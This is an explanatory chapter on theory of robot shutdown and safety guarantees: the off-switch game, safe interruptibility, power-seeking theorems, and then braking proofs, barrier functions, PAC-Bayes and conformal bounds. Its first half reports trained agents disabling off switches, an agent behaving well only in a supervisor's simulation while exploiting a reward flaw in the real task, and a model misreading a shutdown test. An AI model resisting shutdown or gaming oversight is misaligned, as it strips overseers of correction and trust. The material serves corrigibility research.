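A robot's controller can also stop because a person switches it off, and the worry is that the robot will prevent this. Stephen Omohundro, whose goal-preservation argument came up under self-modification, also argued that staying on helps with almost any goal, because an agent that is off achieves nothing. Theorists have since proved results that support this worry and results that count against it, and the same checks apply to both.

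### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that maximises a human's utility without knowing it exactly. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. Acting at once, which bypasses its off switch, yields U, and switching itself off yields 0. The robot can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

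Suppose the robot's action has value U, which is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the human knows U and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the human stops the robot exactly when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot believes U could be either positive or negative.

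If the human makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth

0.6 · (1 − p) · 10 − 0.4 · p · 10 = 6 − 10p.

At p = 0.4 this falls to 2, and above that the robot does better by disabling the switch. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, the threshold equals the probability that the robot's own best guess is wrong, so the robot defers only if the human errs less often than it would alone. If the robot learns enough to raise its probability of being right from 0.6 to 0.95, the threshold drops to 0.05, and it has less reason to leave the switch alone even though the human is as reliable as before.

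Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an error rate that falls as the stakes rise, rather than a fixed one. Their human lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. In our example the error rate reaches 0.4 when β is about 25. They also say that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't defer to the toddler by offering an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

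Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful.

On a real robot, the human's decision has to reach the controller. Suppose the human is always right but the radio link loses one message in twenty. Waiting for the decision is then worth 5.8 instead of 6 if the robot treats silence as permission, and 5.7 if it treats silence as refusal. Waiting still beats acting at once in both designs, but most owners would choose the second because that robot never acts against a stop command.

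The theorem also assumes that waiting for the human's answer loses no value. If the delay reduces the value by c, waiting is worth 6 − 10p − c, so with a human who errs 10% of the time, the robot stops asking once c exceeds 3. A robot driving towards an obstacle at 2 m/s usually can't wait for an answer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that, in their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. This limitation matters for a robot that learns, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

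### A wrong prior

The robot calculates the value of waiting from its own prior, so an error in the prior can remove its reason to defer. Suppose a harmless action is worth 10, a harmful one -10, and shutdown 0. The true probability of harm is 0.4, but a programming mistake sets it to 0.01, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 8.9, so it bypasses the human. With the true probability, acting is worth only 2 on average and waiting is worth 5. If the prior gives harm a probability of zero, even repeated shutdowns don't correct the mistake, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero and the robot attributes every shutdown to human error.

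Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which errors in the robot's model of the reward function remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) He argues for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. On a wheeled robot, that module could be a relay that cuts power to the motors and that the software cannot override.

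*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether treating a shutdown command as evidence about what the human values is a feature or a bug in a robot. It looks like a bug for an emergency stop, which has to work even when the robot's beliefs are wrong. But a robot that obeys shutdown commands regardless of its beliefs will also obey one from a toddler.

Many robots would estimate human preferences with a machine-learning model, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses this case. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if its model retains some uncertainty. An engineer can check for this uncertainty before switching the robot on, and a model that outputs a single best guess fails the check.

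### What the human cannot see

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code meant to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

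| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the optimal assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its interests.

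Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, and that it never needs to ask if the human's observations add nothing to its own. They also prove that giving the human more information can lead to less deference. This happens in an invented warehouse example where a robot knows its load, an operator watches the corridor, and all six cases are equally likely. The numbers are the value of driving through.

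| Corridor | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | +5 | +5 |
| Wet | −3 | +4 |
| Crowded | +2 | −8 |

At first the operator can tell only whether the corridor is clear. Under the best plan, the robot always asks and she agrees only if the corridor is clear, which earns 1.7 on average. A new camera then lets her distinguish a wet corridor from a crowded one. Under the new best plan, she agrees if the corridor is clear or wet, and the robot asks only when its load is heavy, which raises the average to 2.2. Her answers now suit heavy loads, so a robot with a light load does better without asking.

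If the robot could also report its load, the best plan would be to ask every time, for an average of 2.7. This agrees with a general result in the paper that the human can make every decision if the assistant can communicate its entire observation. But a robot with several cameras can't send an operator everything it sees in a form she can absorb, and Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can also reduce deference.

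The off-switch theorem therefore carries over only under certain conditions. Engineers can measure how often operators err, how much harm a delay causes and how many messages get lost. But they can't measure whether the robot's prior over human preferences is right, so they should rely on the relay rather than the theorem for emergency stops.

### Learning from interruptions

A robot that starts with no reason to avoid its off switch may acquire one during training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These shutdowns reduce the reward from going outside, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner still wants the boxes fetched.

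Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether an algorithm has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step, both move the relevant entry towards

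r + γ · Q(next state, next action).

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the next action its table rates highest, whereas Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, even if an operator forced it.

Suppose γ is 0.5. A robot can earn 1 per turn in a main aisle, where an operator often interrupts it, or 0.9 per turn in a side aisle, where nobody does. Without interruptions, the main aisle is worth 2 and the side aisle 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the turns in the main aisle and an interrupted turn earns nothing, the main aisle is worth at most 1.75. A robot trained with Sarsa learns this lower value and uses the side aisle to avoid the operator, while one trained with Q-learning learns the value without interruptions and keeps using the main aisle.

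Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action chosen by its own policy instead of the forced one. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly and are common in robotics, can also be made safely interruptible. They call AIXI "not a good candidate" because it doesn't explore enough, but they prove a weaker form of the property for an agent that explores at random, in any deterministic computable environment.

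The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of fully visible states, each reachable from every other, and a robot that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A building with an open staircase does not meet these conditions, just as it did not meet those of other learning theorems, so the robot has to train somewhere like the padded pen.

The exploration requirement means that the robot must sometimes ignore the button while it learns, though less and less often. If the operator always stopped it in some state, it would never learn what its other actions do there. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot obeys on turn t with probability 1 − 1/log t. After a million turns, or 28 hours at ten turns a second, it would still follow its own policy on about seven of the hundred turns in a ten-second stop. After three years, it would do so on about five. Designers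 can make the robot ignore the button less often by replacing the numerator in 1/log t with a smaller constant, but it then explores less in the states where people stop it.

A robot that has already learned the optimal policy for the task without interruptions avoids this problem, because it can obey every interruption and still meet the definition. Robots that learn alongside other learning robots need a further theorem, because each one changes the others' environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definitions to that case.

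### What trained agents did

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested two learning agents of the time on a small grid with an off switch. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its path leads through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can take a detour to a button that disables this mechanism. An agent that doesn't use the button loses 100 points in half of its episodes and averages less than zero, while an agent that uses it can average around 40.

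A2C, a policy-search method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. The theorem would suggest this result, although its proof covers only the tabular case and Rainbow uses a neural network. Rainbow avoided the button only after a small change to the code. When the mechanism overrode Rainbow's action, the learning rule had to record the action that took place instead of the one Rainbow had proposed. An engineer who relies on the theorem should check this detail in the robot's software.

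*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as A2C and Sarsa do, or about another one, as Q-learning does. The modified Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

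They tested four algorithms on the off-switch grid and on a reduced version of another gridworld, where a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later actions partly random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn more, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions ignores all of them, so a robot trained this way could learn to leave its stop button alone but fail to learn to avoid a habit that wears out its steering. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by treating damage as part of the environment and only the operator's interruptions as changes to the action.

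In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor ran a simulation of the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, and the supervisor caught it every time. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning earned less reward than the evolution strategy, but its behaviour made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

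Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models from 2025 text versions of the gridworlds without describing the rules or rewards. On the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum. However, its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption cell for an item, walked into it, and concluded that it had collected the item. A high score on a shutdown test therefore doesn't establish that a system accepts shutdown. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but not on the off-switch grid.

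The safe interruptibility guarantee holds unchanged for a robot that runs one of the covered algorithms with a table of values, in an environment that meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem guarantees nothing for a robot that uses a neural network, so the evidence there has to come from tests like these.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how often staying on is the best choice if we don't know the agent's goal. Suppose a robot can either switch off for good or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms, and only its long-run average reward counts. Any four different numbers can be assigned as rewards to the four final states in 24 ways. Switching off gets the highest number in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Staying on is therefore optimal for three quarters of these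 reward functions.

Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for finite Markov decision processes. "Most reward functions" refers to this kind of count, which compares a reward function with its rearrangements. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)],

where V*(s, R) is the best achievable value from s under reward function R. The formula leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it can pick the larger of two random numbers, and its power is 2/3.

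An agent loses little power when it is shut down if the shutdown is easy to reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their powers differ by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an optimal robot that always restarts on the next turn loses at most 0.01. A robot that is permanently shut down can lose far more.

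The theorem requires a finite set of states, a policy that sees the current state, and a policy that is optimal. Most robots violate the last two requirements. A more basic difficulty is that the theorem is about most reward functions, while a robot has one, chosen by its designers, who might have included a large reward for stopping on command. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that getting from a count of reward functions to a probability that an action is optimal also requires credences about which reward function the agent has.

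The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals but disputes how much it supports the worry about powerful AI. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that a rational agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. The last of these biases agrees with Turner and colleagues' result. He doesn't find a bias towards the other means that are supposed to serve almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, and he concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

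### From optimal policies to trained robots

Optimality is the easiest assumption to remove. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces it with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision-maker's parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose the robot with three rooms chooses at random, with higher probabilities for higher rewards. It is not optimal, but averaged over the 24 arrangements, it ends up in each final state a quarter of the time and stays on three quarters of the time. The paper shows that any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. A robot programmed to return to its dock regardless of its reward function is not retargetable.

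It is less clear whether training makes a robot retargetable in this sense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power for most reward functions, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. In the off-switch grid, whether an agent learned to press the button depended on that condition. A2C and Rainbow trained on the same reward, which clearly favoured pressing it, but only A2C learned to do so.

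So the power-seeking theorem doesn't show whether a particular trained robot will resist or accept shutdown. When a theorem's premise is false, its conclusion may still be true, and A2C disabled its switch even though no one had proved that its policy was optimal. The same applies to the reassuring theorems. If a robot's prior is wrong, the off-switch theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will defer, but it might still do so.

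The underlying concern depends on much weaker assumptions than the theorem does. If a robot can affect its off switch and earns more reward by staying on, then training it to earn more reward may teach it to interfere with the switch. Engineers who know the robot's reward function can check for this incentive without counting other reward functions, by comparing the most reward the robot could earn with the switch working and with it disabled. On the off-switch grid, the difference is more than 60 points per episode. If they find a difference like that on a real robot, they should move the switch out of its reach or change the reward before training it.

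## Replace the ideal theorem by one with error margins

Many of the theorems discussed so far guarantee nothing if a robot violates one of their assumptions. Control engineers and roboticists have proved others that include the size of the errors as a variable, so an engineer can plug in the measured error of a sensor or brake and calculate how strong the guarantee is. Four kinds of these theorems are especially useful for robots.

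- *Hybrid-system proofs* cover a robot's motion for every delay and error within stated limits.
- *Control barrier functions* correct any command that would take the robot out of a safe set of states.
- *PAC-Bayes bounds* limit how often a trained policy fails, on average, in new environments.
- *Conformal prediction* turns a robot's past errors into a range for its next one.

### The braking proof with its margins

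The braking robot drives at 2 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes nominally decelerate it at 2 m/s². Each row of the table adds one error to those in the rows above it.

| What the proof allows for | The robot brakes at a reading of |
|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 m |
| 0.1 s between readings | 1.2 m |
| A sensor that overestimates by up to 15 cm | 1.35 m |
| Brakes that may give only 1.5 m/s² | 1.68 m |

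The last figure is 4/3 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.683 m, so the designers should round it up to 1.69 m. The proof works as it did for 1.35 m. A reading above 1.69 m leaves more than 1.34 m at the next reading, and even the weak brakes stop the robot within that distance. So if the robot starts far enough away and brakes fully at the first reading of 1.69 m or less, it never hits the obstacle.

Allowing for weak brakes adds 33 cm to the threshold, more than the sensor error or the processor's delay, which adds 20 cm. A more accurate range sensor could lower the threshold by at most 15 cm, while showing that the brakes always deliver 2 m/s² would lower it by 33 cm. Other errors raise the threshold further. For example, a speedometer that may read 0.1 m/s too low adds about 15 cm.

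Mitsch and colleagues proved more general results of this kind with a theorem prover. Their models are hybrid systems, which combine a controller that decides at separate moments with a body that moves continuously. For a robot that may accelerate at up to A until its next decision, at most τ seconds later, they require

distance > v²/2b + (A/b + 1) · (Aτ²/2 + τv).

With v = 2 m/s, A = b = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.1 s, this gives 1.42 m instead of 1.2 m. The robot covers 21 cm during the delay and reaches 2.2 m/s. It then needs 1.21 m to stop, which is 21 cm more than it would need from 2 m/s. The braking robot avoids the extra distance only because 2 m/s is its top speed.

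They also prove separate theorems for errors in location, speed and braking. For location, the controller adds the error to the distance. For speed, it uses the highest speed consistent with the speedometer. For braking, it replaces b with the weakest braking that can occur. Anyone who needs all three margins at once on a robot that also steers still has to prove the combined theorem.

### Moving obstacles and robots that have to arrive

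No braking rule can prevent every collision with a moving obstacle, because a person can walk into a stationary robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property called passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is already standing still. The proof requires an upper limit V on the obstacle's speed. The obstacle can move up to Vv/b while the robot brakes, so the required distance grows by that amount, plus a further amount for the delay.

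With all the margins in the table included, allowing for a person approaching at 1 m/s raises the braking robot's threshold from 1.68 m to 3.12 m. Its five-bit register can hold values only up to 3.1 m, so the designers would have to lower the robot's top speed a little or fit a longer register.

The effect is larger in tight spaces. According to Mitsch and colleagues, a robot with A = b = 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 s may drive at 1.85 m/s when the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away and cannot move. If obstacles may move at 2 m/s, the limit is 0.61 m/s. At a door with 25 cm of clearance, the limit falls from 0.63 m/s to zero. (Their table of minimum distances for moving obstacles repeats the values for stationary ones. When robot and obstacle both move at 2 m/s, their formula gives 3.82 m, not the printed 1.42 m.)

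A robot that never moves satisfies all these safety theorems, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robots can reach a goal. To stop inside a target region, the robot must approach it slowly enough that the distance it covers during one delay, plus its braking distance, fits inside the region. At 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes and delay, the region must be more than 11 cm long. For crossing an intersection, the proof also assumes that the obstacle has a minimum speed, because nobody could guarantee that the robot gets across if the obstacle could stay in the intersection forever.

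These distances are calculated from a formula, not measured on a robot. The theorem prover checks that they follow from the model, and much of that work is automatic. In an earlier proof by the same group, the prover carried out 85% of the steps by itself, according to the 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*. The survey also warns of the "reality gap" between such models and the world.

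Margins partly solve this. The model no longer has to match the robot exactly, because the proof covers every robot within the limits, but it guarantees nothing outside them. If oil on the floor reduces the braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.0 m to stop and may have only 1.34 m, in which case it hits the obstacle at about 1.15 m/s. A runtime monitor can detect some violations of the limits, though possibly too late to prevent a collision.

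### Control barrier functions

A hybrid-system proof covers a particular model of the controller. A control barrier function lets engineers keep almost any controller, including a neural network, and correct its commands just before they reach the motors.

The barrier function h gives a number for every state of the robot, and the safe set contains the states where h is zero or more. The correction keeps the robot there by enforcing

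rate of change of h ≥ −α · h,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h.) As h gets smaller, the condition allows it to fall more and more slowly. It can shrink towards zero exponentially, but it can't become negative.

For the braking robot, let h be the distance ahead minus the stopping distance, d − v²/2b. The condition then limits the acceleration a that the controller may command:

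a ≤ b · (αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s may hold its speed until it is 3 m from the obstacle. At that speed, it must brake at half strength when it is 2 m away and at full strength when it is 1 m away. With α = 10 per second, it may hold its speed until it is 1.2 m away, but must then brake much more sharply. In the safe set, the acceleration limit is never below −b, so the filter never requires more braking than the robot can produce.

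A safety filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the original controller's output. If that output is already permitted, the filter doesn't change it.

The proof assumes that the controller acts continuously. With α = 20, the filter allows full speed until the robot is 1.1 m away. If the next command comes 0.1 s later, the robot is then 0.9 m away and can no longer stop in time. Designers therefore have to choose α to suit the control rate or add a margin for the delay.

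*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a test of such a filter on a Segway-type robot, which balances on two wheels and had to keep its tilt within π/12 radians (15°) of upright. A robot that is at 14° and tipping quickly cannot recover in time, so the barrier function has to account for the speed of tipping as well as the tilt, much as the braking robot's includes v²/2b. The robot left the safe range in one experiment without the filter and stayed inside it in another with the filter running on a small onboard computer.

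This pair of runs shows that the filter can work on hardware, but two runs are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The robot's filter also differed slightly from what the theorem covers, because the engineers computed a safe set and then fitted a polynomial to it to get a formula. A guarantee for the computed set extends to the fitted one only if someone checks the error of the fit.

### A barrier function that allows for measurement error

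A safety filter that receives an estimate of the state guarantees only that the estimate stays in the safe set, so the robot's true state may still leave it. In simulations, *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) added errors that made a system appear further inside its safe set than it was. An ordinary barrier function then let the real system leave the set, while versions with a sufficient margin kept it inside.

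Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how large the margin has to be. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than e. The filter evaluates everything at the estimated state and enforces the stricter condition

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h + e · (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ · |u|).

The three constants measure how quickly parts of the ordinary condition can change with the state. L₁ applies to the change in h that happens without any command, L₂ to α · h, and L₃ to the effect of the command u. The last term grows with u because the same uncertainty about the robot's state can cause a larger error in the predicted effect of a stronger command.

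If the braking robot knows its speed exactly but may overestimate the distance by up to 15 cm, the error affects only the term α · h, and subtracting 0.15 m from h corrects for it. With α = 10 and b = 2 m/s², the robot may hold full speed until it measures a distance of 1.35 m. With b = 1.5 m/s², it may do so until 1.68 m. The hybrid-system proof gives the same thresholds, but the filter starts braking gently there instead of at full strength.

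Dean and colleagues' definition does not limit the size of a command, but real motors and brakes have limits. Suppose the true h is 0.1 m, and the sensor underestimates the distance by 0.1 m. With α = 10, the robust filter requires braking at 3.5 m/s², but the brakes can provide only 2 m/s². Full braking would still be safe, but it would not satisfy the theorem's condition. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often let the filter break the condition at a high penalty, so that it always returns some command. When the filter breaks the condition, the proof no longer applies.

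One way to respect the limits is to build the safe set from a backup manoeuvre that the robot can always carry out, such as braking to a stop. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) combines this method with the margin for measurement error and reports safe operation in experiments on a Segway.

Dean and colleagues make a more basic assumption about the sensor, which is that a perfect interpreter could recover the exact state from its measurement. All the error then comes from an imperfect interpreter, such as a trained network. This assumption can be reasonable for a camera that watches a marker of known size. It fails at a clean glass door, where the image may be the same whether the door is open or shut. Two states with the same image get the same estimate, so training cannot make e small for both.

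### Bounds for environments the robot has never seen

The first two methods need a model of how the robot moves and a limit on each error. Such limits may not be available for a neural network that steers between obstacles or picks up unfamiliar objects. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) starts from example environments instead. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".

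The engineers collect N environments drawn independently from a distribution they don't have to know. They must also be able to run any policy in each environment, usually in a simulator, and score the run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). For obstacle avoidance, a clean run scores 0 and a collision scores 1.

1. Before looking at the environments, they choose a distribution P₀ over policies. P₀ plays the part of a prior, but the theorem holds even if it is a bad one.
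2. They use the environments to choose a new distribution P, which gives more weight to policies that did well.
3. In each new environment, the robot draws a policy from P and follows it.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

```
true average cost  ≤  training cost  +  √( (KL(P, P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N )
```

The KL divergence measures how far P has moved from P₀. This term penalises overfitting, because a policy picked from a huge collection may have done well in training by luck. If P₀ gives 50 policies equal weight and P puts all its weight on one, the divergence is ln 50, or 3.9. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.08, so a policy that crashed in 5% of the training environments crashes in at most 13% of new ones, on average. A tighter version of the bound, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their results, is harder to write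 down but easy to compute.

In the main simulation, a wheeled robot drives at 2.5 m/s for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders. It has a depth sensor with 20 rays and turns away from whatever is close. The 50 policies differ in how strongly they react. The table compares the guaranteed limit with the failure rate in 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed limit on failures | Measured failures |
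|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More data hardly improved the robot, but it brought the bound much closer to the robot's actual performance. The gap was wider for a neural network that chose how a robot arm should grasp objects. After training on 2,000 objects, the arm was guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6%, and it succeeded with 82% of 1,000 new objects, again in simulation. Without the penalty for complexity, the same network had a success rate of 78%, so in this case the bound also helped to train a better policy.

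In the hardware test, a 75-gram Parrot Swing drone flew at 2 m/s between cylinders inside a net. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because a drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The test also did not cover real sensing, because the drone carried no depth sensor. Cameras around the net tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a sensor with 40 rays would have measured.

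Strictly, the theorem covers only the simulated environments, because the training set came from them. The real flights involved air currents and radio delays that the simulator may not have reproduced. Simulations run quickly enough to make the bound very strong. If one of the 50 policies had no collision in about 1,270 training environments, the tighter bound would limit its failure rate to 1%. Limiting it to one in a million would take about 17.5 million environments without a collision, or two days of computing for one policy at the hundredth of a second per simulation that Majumdar and colleagues report. Even that bound would not limit the robot's failure rate in a real building.

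The paper gives a version of the guarantee for new environments that differ from the training ones, which requires a limit on the KL divergence between the two distributions. In its example, the obstacles in the new environments are 11 cm larger in radius on average. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate falls from 93% without the shift to 80.3% with it. The measured rate with the shift was 91.8%. The limit on the divergence is hard to know. If the new buildings have glass doors and none of the training buildings did, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

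It is also easy to treat samples as independent when they aren't. A bound computed from a thousand starting positions in one warehouse covers, at best, new positions in that warehouse, not other warehouses. The average failure rate can also be low even if the robot always fails in some buildings. A robot that fails every time in one building out of twenty and never in the others has an average failure rate of 5%.

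### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, needs neither a model of the robot nor a distribution over policies. It needs a list of past errors. The engineers run the finished system, record n calibration errors and sort them by size. To cover the next error with probability 1 − δ, they take the kth smallest, where

k = (n + 1) · (1 − δ), rounded up.

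With 99 errors and 95% coverage, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. There is at least a 95% probability that the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99.

The proof is by counting. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them all, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95/100. In that case it can't be larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. The argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, and it holds however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor gets a wide interval.

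The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new error from the earlier ones is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. This holds for independent errors from the same distribution, but not for errors from a lens that gets dirtier each day, because the largest tend to come last.

Suppose the braking robot's engineers record how much a sensor overestimates distance in each of 99 readings, and the sensor has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The 95th smallest overestimate will be about 8 cm, so a margin of 8 cm covers the next reading with 95% probability. But at ten readings a second, an error will exceed the margin once every two seconds on average. The engineers should instead use the largest overestimate in each complete approach as one calibration error. The margin will then be larger, but it will cover all the readings in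 the next approach together with 95% probability.

Higher coverage needs more data. For 99.9%, the engineers need at least 999 calibration approaches. With exactly 999, they must use the largest error as the margin, and with fewer, the method returns an infinite margin. The coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true coverage of a particular margin can be higher or lower. With 99 calibration errors, it typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

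Coverage is also an average over situations. Suppose one approach in ten is towards a dark surface, where the sensor's errors are much larger. A margin with 95% coverage might cover every approach to a light surface but only half of those to a dark one. If the robot can tell beforehand which kind of surface it is approaching, the engineers can calibrate a separate margin for each. Otherwise they have to require higher coverage overall.

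### A robot that changes its own errors

Exchangeability is harder to maintain for a robot than for a weather forecast, because a robot's actions influence what it sees next. Suppose engineers calibrate the sensor while the robot drives at 1 m/s and get a margin of 8 cm. Because the margin is small, they let the robot drive at 2 m/s. If vibration at the higher speed doubles the Gaussian error from 5 to 10 cm, the same margin, which covered 95% of readings at 1 m/s, covers only about 79% at 2 m/s.

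The same thing can happen without any engineer. If a planner keeps further from obstacles when its margin is wide, the robot will observe them from different distances and angles than it did during calibration. If those views are harder to interpret, its errors grow. Recalibrating then changes the margin, which changes how the robot drives, and there may be no guarantee that this process converges.

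The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy, including its margin, before the last round of calibration. The engineers then check whether the errors in that round justify the margin. If not, they choose a larger one and collect fresh data. Each repetition is another chance to pass by luck, so they have to allow for the number of attempts.

Another option is to adjust the margin during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it a little after each success. Some of these methods guarantee that the long-run share of misses approaches 5% even if the errors are not exchangeable. This is useful when misses do little harm. But a robot that discovers a miss only by hitting something needs a guarantee for the next approach, which a long-run average doesn't provide.

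### Distilling a planner into a policy

Some recent robot policies start from a planner with provable properties, but part of the proof no longer applies when the policy runs on the robot. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies rules about what a robot has to know before it acts. In the paper's example, a household robot must not let a person leave until it is confident that they have what they need for the day. If the reward depends only on the outcome, a robot trained by reinforcement learning may guess from other clues that the person needs an umbrella and never ask.

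A belief-space planner handles such rules directly, because it plans over beliefs instead of states. But it needs an up-to-date belief at every moment, which is hard to compute from camera images. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore run the planner offline in a simulator. The planner assumes the target object is in the most likely place, plans a route there and looks. If the object isn't there, it revises its belief and plans again. They then train a neural network to imitate these runs from raw images, which is called distillation.

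A network with a memory of the whole history tends to keep doing what it is doing, so the training gives extra weight to the moments when the planner switches tasks. The network's own successful runs also become training data if they are at most 10% longer than the planner's.

The paper's theorem limits the length of the planner's search. If every new plan would inspect at least a share s of the original probability, the robot finds out what it needs after at most about 1/s plans, because each failed plan rules out at least that share. For the paper's planner, s is one sixth, and the exact limit is seven replans. The proof assumes that the hidden object doesn't move, the sensor makes no errors, and no action closes off part of the search area.

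The network was tested in a simulated scavenger hunt, where a robot has to find a hint in one of several rooms and then go to the marker that the hint describes. The robot fails if it touches a wall, guesses before it has seen the hint, or picks the wrong marker. The network succeeded in more than 90% of runs, and ordinary reinforcement learning in at most 5%. One of the reinforcement learners found the hint almost every time but never learned to use it. Each method was trained only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

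Training used floorplans with three to six rooms. The success rate was 80% with eight rooms, 50% with twelve, and 36% with eighteen. A PAC-Bayes bound from the training floorplans would not cover this kind of shift.

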